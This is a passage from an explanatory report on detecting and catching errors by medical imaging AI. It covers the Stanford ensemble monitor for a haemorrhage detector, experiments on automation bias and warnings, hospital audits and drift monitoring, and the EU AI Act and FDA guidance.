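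A single threshold can also miss far more failures in some conditions than in others. Pham and colleagues added blur, noise and other distortions to their video at five levels of severity, and chose a threshold that missed 10% of failures overall. It missed 5% at the most severe level and 50.5% at the mildest. Setting a separate threshold for each level brought the miss rate close to 10% at every level, but raised the false alarm rate at the mildest level from 13% to 59%.

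Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold. Vishwakarma and Lin propose a method in which experts label some of the inputs that arrive during use, and the software updates the threshold to keep the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses below a limit, such as 5%. *ASAT* (2025), which presents a related method that also updates the scoring, states that its guarantee holds only while the unfamiliar inputs keep coming from the same distribution. After a shift, the process has to start again. The paper focuses on new kinds of content and leaves changes in noise or resolution, which a new scanner might bring, to future work. In radiotherapy, each label would require an expert to assess a contour.

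### Five models check a commercial haemorrhage detector

The Stanford system, the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), checks AI that looks for intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, on head CT scans. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested it on an FDA-cleared commercial product. The product reports whether it found a haemorrhage and on which slices, but doesn't give access to its internal features or probabilities.

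EMM therefore takes only the answer from the product. Five other neural networks, which the researchers trained on 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition, analyse the same scan and each give a yes or no. The number that agree with the product determines the level of confidence in its answer.

| Product's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
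| Haemorrhage | All five agree | Three or four agree | Two or fewer agree |
| No haemorrhage | All five agree | One to four agree | None agree |

In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey writes that the radiologist sees the confidence level as green, yellow or red. Decreased confidence is a flag that the radiologist should review the scan without relying on the AI product.

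The test set contained 2,919 scans, 1,315 of them with a haemorrhage. The product was wrong on 592 scans. The paper's counts imply that it missed 532 haemorrhages and reported 60 that were not there.

All five networks agreed with the product on 1,617 scans, but the product was wrong on 138 of these, including 117 where it missed a haemorrhage. Almost a quarter of its errors would therefore have appeared in green. Most of the 138 scans showed either a very subtle haemorrhage or something that closely resembled one. The networks agreed with the product most often when a haemorrhage was large, which is when a radiologist needs the least help. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

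### What the flags would gain and cost

Haemorrhages were much more common in the test set than in most hospital settings, so the researchers resampled the scans to simulate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They then calculated how much more accurate, in relative terms, the product's answers would be if radiologists corrected every flagged error. At 5% prevalence, for example, the share of positive answers that were right would rise from about 46% to 63%, a gain of 38%.

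The last two columns of the table show the published percentages as numbers of scans, calculated using the product's error rates in the study. The calculation assumes that the false alarm rate is a share of all scans, which fits the published figures best.

| Prevalence | Product's answer | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarm rate | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
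|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Haemorrhage | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| 30% | No haemorrhage | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | Haemorrhage | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| 15% | No haemorrhage | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | Haemorrhage | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| 5% | No haemorrhage | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that flagging positive answers is worthwhile at every prevalence, but that flagging negative answers has a clear net benefit only at 30% prevalence. At lower prevalences, most negative answers are correct, so the detector has few errors to find and many correct answers it could flag by mistake.

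They compare a relative gain in accuracy with a false alarm rate, although these are percentages of different things, and they give no extra weight to a missed haemorrhage. At 5% prevalence, the flags on negative answers would identify four missed haemorrhages and prompt 14 unnecessary reviews per 1,000 scans. Many radiologists might accept that, since a missed haemorrhage can be fatal and a second look at a CT scan takes minutes.

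A greater weakness is the number of errors EMM would miss. It flags a negative answer only if all five networks disagree with it, which would catch about a fifth of the missed haemorrhages. Across positive and negative answers at 5% prevalence, it would raise about 30 flags per 1,000 scans. Half would be correct, catching only 15 of the product's 56 errors. The liver detector was set to catch 90% of failures, and one in 20 of its flags was correct. Much of the difference in the share of correct flags comes from where the researchers set the threshold and how often the monitored model was wrong, so it does not show that EMM is the better detector.

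Hospitals would also need to know how common haemorrhage is among their own patients. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* and the paper's results section both link the net gain on negative answers to emergency departments. But the paper's methods section reports that, among 8,935 scans at Stanford, haemorrhage was least common in the emergency department, at 7%, compared with 9% for outpatients and 35% for inpatients. By that count, inpatients would benefit most from flags on negative answers.

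### Which benefits were calculated

No radiologist used EMM in the study. Radiologists helped to set the thresholds and label the scans, but the researchers measured agreement by running software on stored scans. They calculated the gains in accuracy by assuming that radiologists would always read a flagged scan correctly. The gains are therefore upper limits for the chosen thresholds, and the real gains could be smaller because many of the difficult scans showed subtle haemorrhages that a radiologist could also miss. The software put more than half of scans in the "increased confidence" category, but Stanford Medicine reports this figure as the share of cases in which EMM increased clinicians' confidence.

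A product's own confidence score offers a check that takes less work. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, a 2026 study of another haemorrhage detector, considered sending every scan with a confidence score below 60% for review. This would have added 73 scans (2.46% of the total) and reduced missed haemorrhages from 19 to 16, so most of the misses had scores above the threshold.

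### Differences between patients and the need for labelled scans

In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that EMM's performance differed by gender, age and race. They suggest this was because some groups were scarce in the training data or because the training and test patients differed. They do not say in the brief how large the differences were or which groups fared worse. If agreement between the networks is less reliable for one group, a threshold that suits patients on average will produce more false alarms, more missed errors or both for that group. To check this, a hospital would need enough known errors in each group, which multiplies the number of labelled scans required.

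EMM also needs a new set of labelled training scans for each task. Fang and colleagues found that the benefit of more training data began to level off at around 10,000 scans, although at 5% prevalence small networks trained on only 918 scans did best. They suggest using language models to extract the labels from existing radiology reports. This could work for a yes-or-no finding such as haemorrhage, but not for contours, which reports don't contain.

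For some contouring tasks, a hospital could compare existing programs instead of training its own. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, combined three programs that outline the hippocampus and found that high uncertainty in the combined output flagged gross failures. The hospital would still need expert contours to set the uncertainty threshold.

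## Does a warning stop clinicians from following a wrong output?

A warning about a particular case can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but the best evidence comes from pilots in a flight simulator and physicians using a chatbot. Explanations of an AI's reasoning and general cautions about AI have made little difference to clinicians who received wrong advice. None of the experiments behind these findings showed clinicians an out-of-distribution (OOD) flag or asked them to edit contours. The last step of Woodland and colleagues' argument, that a warned clinician will re-examine and correct the contour, therefore depends on results from other tasks.

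### Where the claim comes from

Woodland and colleagues supported this step by citing a review by Goddard and colleagues as evidence on the effect of displaying low confidence. The review covered 74 studies, many from outside healthcare. Its abstract lists "updated confidence levels" among the factors that reduce automation bias, but does not specify who took part in the research behind this finding.

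Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), which contains a longer version of the review, cites only one source for the claim. That source, McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), reports an experiment on pilots, not clinicians. Baroudi and colleagues later listed displaying uncertainty among possible ways to prevent automation bias in radiotherapy.

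### Pilots in simulated ice

Ice on the wing or tail can make an aircraft stall, and the pilot has to choose a recovery technique quickly. McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network decision aid that detected icing and helped them respond to it. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw a display of the aid's current confidence and its recent trend.

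The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Goddard reports how often pilots followed the advice.

| What the pilots saw | Advice was correct | Pilots followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability only | 70% | 88% |
| High current confidence | 89% | 80% |
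| Variable current confidence | 50% | 38% |
| Low current confidence | 25% | 31% |

Pilots who knew only the overall reliability followed the advice more often than its accuracy justified. Those who could see the current confidence followed the advice about 50 percentage points less often when confidence was low than when it was high. This is good evidence that people will use a confidence value that changes from case to case.

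The table does not show whether pilots could tell right advice from wrong advice. If there were only two possible responses, and a pilot followed 31% of the low-confidence advice regardless of whether it was right, the pilot would respond correctly 0.31 × 0.25 + 0.69 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. Rejecting all of it would raise this to 75%. The drop in stalls is therefore more convincing than the match between compliance and accuracy.

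The warning had advantages in the experiment that it would not have in a clinic. When the aid showed low confidence, its advice was wrong three times out of four, whereas only about one in 20 flags from the liver detector would be right. The pilots also found out within moments whether a response had worked, because the aircraft either recovered or kept shaking, while a physician who accepts a wrong contour gets no such signal.

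### Advice about the problem or about the response

An earlier icing experiment by Sarter, which Goddard also summarises, tested whether the form of the advice mattered. A status display showed pilots the icing problem, while a command display showed them what to do. Nine pilots used each display, nine flew without an aid, and each pilot flew 20 approaches.

Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Goddard suggests that pilots under time pressure are tempted to rely on a command because it removes a step from their own decision.

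An automated contour resembles a command because it gives the clinician a finished answer to approve. An OOD flag resembles a status display, but it doesn't show where the contour is wrong, so the clinician still has to find the error with the wrong contour on the screen. Sarter's results suggest that the answer itself can do harm, and adding a flag may not be enough to undo that harm.

### Reminders to check

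A simpler warning reminds people to check the output every time. Skitka tested this in a later version of the flight task, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Some received prompts to verify the automated aid's output. According to Goddard, the prompts did not reduce commission errors.

Training reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed. Those who had learned about automation bias and its typical errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told that they must verify the aid's instructions and 3.84 for those told only that they could. The training did not reduce omission errors, which are the main danger when a detector fails to flag a bad contour.

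A warning can draw attention to an error without leading to its correction. Mosier and colleagues gave 48 airline pilots different kinds of training and showed some of them prompts to verify the automation, but neither measure had a significant effect on errors. In 21% of one group of events, crews noticed a discrepancy and said so aloud, but did nothing about it. In a study by Guberina and colleagues, physicians likewise moved misplaced bladder contours in the right direction, but not far enough.

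Many pilots also misremembered what they had seen. After a false engine-fire message, almost all of them shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to confirm a fire. In 74% of the two-person crews, at least one pilot recalled a second sign of fire that had never appeared, as did 43% of the pilots flying alone. If clinicians misremember in the same way, their own accounts of whether they checked a flagged contour would be unreliable.

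An OOD flag appears only when the score is high, so it gives clinicians information about the current case that a constant reminder can't. Conference slides from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) describe research by Okamura and Yamada that supports selective warnings. They recommend showing a cue only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting. In their experiment, every kind of cue they tried worked better than none.

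### Confidence values outside aviation

Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the benefit that McGuirl and Sarter found. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested people who managed uncrewed vehicles with the help of automation. Showing them the automation's confidence did not make them better at judging when to use its advice, nor did it save them time. The paper cites two earlier experiments that found the same, and others in which graded alarms worked better than simple on-off ones.

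The paper suggests that the results differed because some participants were busier than others. Participants in the experiments with positive results had a second task, so they may have had less time to check the advice and depended more on the confidence value. This might also explain the icing results, since the pilots had to fly the aircraft while judging the advice. The explanation is untested, but if it is correct, a flag would help most in a busy clinic.

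How a system presents its uncertainty may also matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes one study in which showing high uncertainty significantly reduced users' trust, and another in which a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when users also knew the model's overall accuracy. Goddard describes experiments on combat identification systems in which people relied on the advice more appropriately when the same display showed how reliable it was. A flag on the contour may therefore work better than one in a separate window, though the combat experiments did not test medical images.

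### Explanations that reveal the error

Another approach is to show clinicians why the AI reached its answer, in the hope that they will spot faulty reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. Clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan article on the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part.

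The researchers deliberately trained some models to make biased predictions. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. All the clinicians saw the AI's ratings, and half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results, although it puts the number of participants at 572.

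| AI assistance | Without a heatmap | With a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% correct | Not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps recovered 2.2 points, about a fifth of the loss, and the difference was not statistically significant. The heatmaps could have helped clinicians spot the error, but only if they recognised that the marked area was irrelevant and concluded that the model was wrong. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know beforehand that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients.

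An OOD flag would not require this interpretation from the clinician, because it directly marks the output as suspect. The failure of heatmaps is therefore only weak evidence that flags would fail, but it does show that clinicians may not use evidence of an error even when they are shown it.

Explanations can also increase trust in wrong advice. According to Goddard's thesis, an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues reduced automation bias by making users aware of how a decision aid reasoned. Elsewhere in the thesis, Goddard reports that explaining why the aid might make mistakes led people in the same experiment to trust it more, even when they should not have.

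### Confidence values on chest X-rays

An online experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, came closer to testing a warning because it showed a confidence value beside each piece of advice. The physicians each read eight chest X-rays before seeing advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the abnormality, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison.

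| Explanation | Correct diagnosis after correct advice | Correct diagnosis after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference when the advice was wrong. The boxes helped when the advice was correct, but they also led physicians to agree with the AI after less consideration, whether its advice was right or wrong.

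The confidence values could not have worked as a warning. The researchers chose each one at random between 65% and 94%, so they were no lower when the advice was wrong. Even the lowest value suggested that the AI was probably right. A fair test would have to tie the displayed confidence to the chance of an error, as McGuirl and Sarter did.

### A general caution before mammography

The mammography pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* tested both explanations and general cautions. Its 92 radiologists rated 15 pairs of breasts, and the AI suggestions were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. In the first part, one group saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of the features behind each suggestion. In the second part, radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls,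 or both, while a control group watched no video.

Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected the radiologists' errors. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, but they rarely looked at the chart for more than two seconds. The study divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, about 13 in each, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The study also shows that doubting the AI is not enough to prevent errors. When radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time. Many of these errors came from rejecting correct suggestions, since 73% of all suggestions were correct. A general warning doesn't help a radiologist decide which suggestions to reject. A good detector would, but the radiologist would still have to find the right answer.

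### A traffic light for a chatbot's advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial that comes closest of these experiments to testing the proposed safeguard. It describes the trial as a test of how well physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

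The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each numerical rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the score weights all six cases equally and the ratings helped only on the three with errors, the gain on those three would be about 15 points.

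The traffic light resembles the one in the Stanford haemorrhage monitor, which also uses other models to check an AI's answer, so the trial is encouraging for warnings of this kind. But the physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the result does not show how much the traffic light contributed. The result also may not carry over to imaging, because half of the recommendations contained errors, far more than a good imaging model would make, and checking a written argument is different from finding a misplaced boundary on a scan.

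### Withholding the output

A system can also withhold its output for a suspect scan, which researchers call selective prediction. Challen and colleagues proposed this for scans unlike the training data. The clinician then reads the scan or draws the contour without help, so there is no wrong output to follow.

The contouring experiments give a reason to withhold a suspect output rather than flag it. Guberina and colleagues' physicians left most of the error in place, and Arjmandi and colleagues' oncologists drew the prostate more accurately from scratch. Nobody had warned either group about particular contours, so a flag might have prompted larger corrections, but it would still have left the misleading starting point on the screen.

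The disadvantage of withholding flagged contours is that clinicians lose a good contour with every false alarm. In the liver example, the detector caught 18 failures per 1,000 scans and raised 333 false alarms. Automated contours cut oncologists' median time by 31 minutes in a cervical cancer study. If each wrongly withheld contour added 31 minutes, the false alarms would add about 172 hours of work, or more than nine hours for each failure caught. A false warning would take much less time, because the clinician can look again and keep the contour.

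Hiding the output behind a button would be a compromise, but clinicians may still press the button. The radiologists in the mammography pilot study had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and they clicked for 84% of the mammograms.

A stronger version of the warning would ask clinicians to commit to an opinion before they see a flagged output. Goddard describes an experiment by Madhavan in which 75 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a pump. Those who tended to make their own diagnosis first disagreed with the aid more often. Disagreeing with the aid helps only when the person's own diagnosis is better, which is more likely on scans where the model has failed.

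Software that withholds an output also has to display a notice that it has done so. Otherwise staff may take an empty screen to mean that the AI found nothing, as happened with the children's scans that Sammer described.

### When clinicians stop responding to flags

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore every alarm, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Physicians using the liver detector would have good reason to do this, since dismissing every flag would be correct about 95% of the time.

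A detector that often flags good contours could lose clinicians' trust, including on scans where its flag is right. Research on trust in automation supports this concern. Goddard reports that in Muir's experiments with a simulated industrial process, any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect the result. In another study, operators who had experienced continuous malfunctions eventually stopped relying on the automation, even for tasks it could easily handle.

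In an older mammography study, Moberg and colleagues gave three screening radiologists a computer-aided detection program that correctly cleared only 38% of healthy cases. The radiologists correctly cleared 78% to 92% of these, so they must have dismissed many false prompts. The program was sensitive enough to help them find more cancers, but it did not. The researchers thought that fewer false prompts would have made the radiologists more willing to change their minds. With only three radiologists, the study cannot establish that the false prompts were the cause.

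Clinicians might respond to flags in proportion to how often the flags are right, much as the pilots did with advice. If they acted on a random one in 20 flags, they would re-examine only about one of the 18 failures the liver detector caught. Real clinicians would probably do better, because a quick look would reveal the most obvious failures.

Legal worries could keep clinicians responding to flags. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said this about doubtful prompts. Goddard cites a similar result from an experiment in which 118 auditors relied more on a decision aid when the risk of litigation was high. Clinicians who respond for this reason might look at every flagged scan, but not carefully.

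### When the absence of a flag looks like approval

A detector could also make clinicians less careful with the scans it does not flag. This automation bias towards the detector would lead to omission errors. Automated aids had this effect on Skitka's students and on the radiologists in Taib and colleagues' study. Challen and colleagues note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case as normal.

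AI can also make clinicians more confident without giving them a reason to look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When residents changed their confidence but not the category, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper suggests this may be passive reassurance. A green light like the Stanford monitor's could similarly reassure a clinician who is unsure about a scan.

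Some relaxation is justified, because an unflagged scan is less likely to be a failure. The danger is that clinicians relax more than the detector's sensitivity warrants. Let *s* be the share of failures that the detector flags, *a* the share of flagged failures that clinicians correct, and *b* the share of unflagged failures that they correct:

Share of failures corrected = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

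The table uses invented figures to show how the two problems could affect the result. Clinicians correct half of the failures without a detector, but only 30% of those in unflagged scans when they have one, because they become less careful about these scans.

| Situation | Failures flagged | Flagged failures corrected | Unflagged failures corrected | All failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
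| No detector | None | Not applicable | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitive detector, clinicians respond to flags | 90% | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Sensitive detector, clinicians ignore flags | 90% | 50% | 30% | 48% |
| Less sensitive detector, clinicians respond to flags | 30% | 80% | 30% | 45% |

The sensitive detector is valuable if clinicians respond to its flags. If they ignore the flags but are still reassured when there is no flag, they do slightly worse than they would without a detector. The less sensitive detector does harm even when clinicians respond to its flags, because it leaves most failures unflagged. With these figures, a detector has to flag more than 40% of failures to help at all.

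The threshold is hard to choose because a low one causes more false alarms, which may teach clinicians to ignore flags. A high threshold, like the Stanford monitor's, makes each flag more believable but leaves more failures among the scans that appear safe.

To measure both effects, researchers could give one group of clinicians contours with flags from a real detector, which raises some false alarms and misses some failures, and another group the same contours without flags. They would have to report corrections separately for flagged and unflagged scans, because better correction of the flagged scans could hide worse correction of the rest. The experiment would also need to run long enough, and with few enough failures, for clinicians to get used to the detector.

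## What protects patients from AI errors in hospitals now?

Hospitals depend mainly on clinicians to notice when AI is wrong about a particular scan, and on audits to show when its overall performance is getting worse. Britain's main guidance on monitoring imaging AI does not call for warnings on individual scans. Neither the EU's AI Act nor US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance requires software that recognises out-of-distribution (OOD) scans.

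### What British guidance asks of hospitals

The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance of March 2026 compares monitoring AI tools to the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars, because a tool that worked when it was approved may later work less well. The first step is to list the tools. Since October 2024, British regulations have required a list of software that helps to interpret scans made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT. The list must give each product's maker, name, version and years of installation. The College suggests also listing tools for MRI and ultrasound, which do not use ionising radiation.

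Departments should then monitor whether staff use the tool as intended, whether it receives all the relevant scans and returns results promptly, and how well its results match a reference standard. Ideally this standard is a pathology result or the patient's final outcome, but the College also accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging.

The College illustrates this with a tool that looks for pneumothorax (air that has leaked around a lung) on chest X-rays. The hospital first runs the tool in "shadow mode", in which clinicians cannot see its results. Reviewers compare the results with the radiologists' reports and re-examine the images where the two differ. They can then calculate how many cases the tool might add:

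Enhanced detection rate = cases that the report missed and the AI found ÷ all confirmed cases

If there are 100 confirmed cases and the AI finds six that the reports missed, the rate is 6%. The real gain could be smaller because clinicians would still have to accept the AI's findings.

The hospital repeats the audit once clinicians can see the results. In the College's example, disagreement between the AI and clinicians rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. The College lets the hospital choose the size of each audit, but a small audit may not show whether such a rise is real. With 100 cases per audit, disagreements would rise from three to eight, which could easily happen by chance. With 500 cases, they would rise from 15 to 40, which would rarely happen by chance.

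None of these steps warns clinicians about the scan they are looking at. The College also gives hospitals questions to ask suppliers about drift, failure rates, updates and differences between groups of patients, but none about whether the product can recognise a scan it cannot handle. For individual scans, the College relies on training, in which staff should learn where a tool tends to fail and practise overriding it, ideally on simulated cases.

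### How automation bias can distort an audit

A disagreement rate counts only the AI errors that clinicians did not accept. Suppose an AI tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists working alone would read all 1,000 correctly. In shadow mode, where the radiologists cannot see the AI's results, the disagreement rate is 5%. Once they can see the results, they follow the AI on 20 of the 50 errors, and the rate falls to 3%. The tool appears to have improved, but 20 patients now have wrong reports. Pathology results and patient outcomes could reveal those errors, but this information often takes months to arrive and is not available for every patient.

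Automating the audit does not remove this problem. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues write in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* that most buyers of commercial AI cannot measure its performance themselves and must rely on the vendor. They built a prototype that compares a brain haemorrhage detector's answers with the final radiology reports. Five language models read each report, and the software accepts a reading when at least three agree. Over nine months, the prototype monitored about 16,000 head CT scans from 18 hospitals.

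This makes it practical to check every scan instead of a small sample. However, agreement between pairs of language models ranged from 0.14 to 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reports are also an imperfect reference, because if a radiologist adopted the AI's wrong answer, the software would record a success.

### Input checks, detectors and drift monitoring

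Audits find errors after they have happened. Three kinds of software can give an earlier warning, and each suits a different kind of failure.

An input check applies fixed rules to the information stored with a scan, such as the patient's age, the body part, the scanner model and the protocol. It can stop a child's head CT from going to a tool approved only for adults. In the College's hypothetical case of a child with a haemorrhage, the hospital adopted a rule of this kind, and its reporting system now moves every child's head CT to the top of the list, whatever the scan shows. Such rules need few resources and are easy to understand, but they fail when the stored information is wrong or missing, and they cover only problems that someone has foreseen.

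A scan of a liver surrounded by fluid could pass every input check, because the patient is an adult and the scanner and protocol are on the approved list. Only the image itself shows that the model may fail, so an OOD detector that scores each scan would be useful here.

Drift monitoring looks for changes across many scans. It suits failures such as the mammography upgrade that tripled an AI tool's recall rate.

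| Failure | Input check | OOD detector | Drift monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child's head CT sent to an adult tool | Catches it if the age is recorded | May catch it | Unlikely to notice one scan |
| One adult liver surrounded by fluid | Misses it | May catch it | Unlikely to notice one scan |
| Scanner upgrade that slightly alters every image | Catches it only if the rules cover software versions | Misses most scans if the change is small | Catches it after a delay |

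Detectors and drift monitoring are hard to substitute for each other, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the OOD scores of ordinary scans follow a bell curve, the threshold flags the highest 5%, and an upgrade then raises every score by half a standard deviation. The detector now flags about 13% of scans and lets the other 87% through. But the average score of 100 scans has a standard deviation only a tenth as large as that of a single score, so the same upgrade moves the average by five of its own standard deviations, which drift monitoring would easily detect.

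The result is reversed for one very unusual scan. A score five standard deviations above normal is far over the detector's threshold, but it raises the average of 100 scans by only half of that average's standard deviation, which is too small a change to notice.

### Statistical process control

Factories use statistical process control to tell a real change in production from ordinary variation. One common tool is the cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. A hospital could apply it to the average OOD score of each day's scans:

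*Cₜ* = max(0, *Cₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − 0.5)

Here *xₜ* is how far the day's average lies above its usual level, in standard deviations, and *C* is the running total. Subtracting 0.5 each day keeps the total near zero when nothing has changed. Suppose the hospital sets the alarm at 5, and an upgrade raises the daily average by 1.5 standard deviations. The total grows by about one a day, so the alarm goes off on about the fifth day. A hospital that takes 50 scans a day would have read about 250 scans by then, which staff might need to review again.

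*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested a system that scores individual images and monitors a stream of them. The system recognised 98.0% of CT images taken in the wrong plane, 98.4% of X-rays that did not show the chest, and 85.4% of children's chest X-rays mixed in with adults'.

In simulations of drift, the system detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day, with few false alarms. It would miss about one in seven of the children's X-rays when checking them individually, but would quickly detect that they had become the norm. A complete switch is much easier to detect than the changes most hospitals would experience, such as a slow increase in older patients. An input check could also catch all three kinds of image if the stored information were correct. The researchers tested whether the system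 recognised unfamiliar images, not how many model failures it would catch.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article explicitly names as automation bias.

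An OOD detector could help users notice anomalies, but Article 14 does not require one. A company might argue that clear instructions and an easy way to reject a contour are enough. Article 14's emphasis on awareness is also a weakness, because learning about automation bias did not reduce omission errors among Skitka's students, and videos about the pitfalls of AI did not significantly reduce radiologists' errors.

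Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the original date for medical devices as 2 August 2027 and attributes the delay to missing standards, guidance and assessment bodies.

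The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged but allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so it could narrow Article 14 for medical devices before the article applies to them. The Act still places a milder duty on companies and hospitals, which must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

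Some products may escape the high-risk rules for years. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported before the amendment passed that systems already on the market at the deadline would not have to comply unless their makers significantly modified them. Systems intended for public authorities would have a later deadline. Companies update imaging models regularly, so whether existing models must comply will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

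A separate reform could remove medical devices from most of the Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would amend the Act's list of product laws as part of a wider overhaul of device regulation. The Act's rules on human oversight do not apply directly to products in the second of the list's two sections. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV association warned against moving medical devices there. The association represents German inspection companies, which have a commercial interest in the law's product-testing requirements.

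On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee supported removing requirements that overlap with medical device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices and wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a final text.

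### FDA guidance

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The revision has little direct effect on imaging AI, which still counts as a medical device, but it indicates how the FDA regards automation bias.

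Law firms describe the change differently. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias, while AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the agency still warns about it, especially when decisions are urgent. An analysis in the National Law Review suggests how both can be right. The FDA removed most of the language about urgent decisions from one of the exemption's four tests, but added urgency and the level of automation to another, which concerns whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves.

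In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI that does count as a device, covering testing, labelling and plans for monitoring performance after sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. FDA guidance only makes recommendations, so even guidance that favoured OOD detectors would not make them compulsory.

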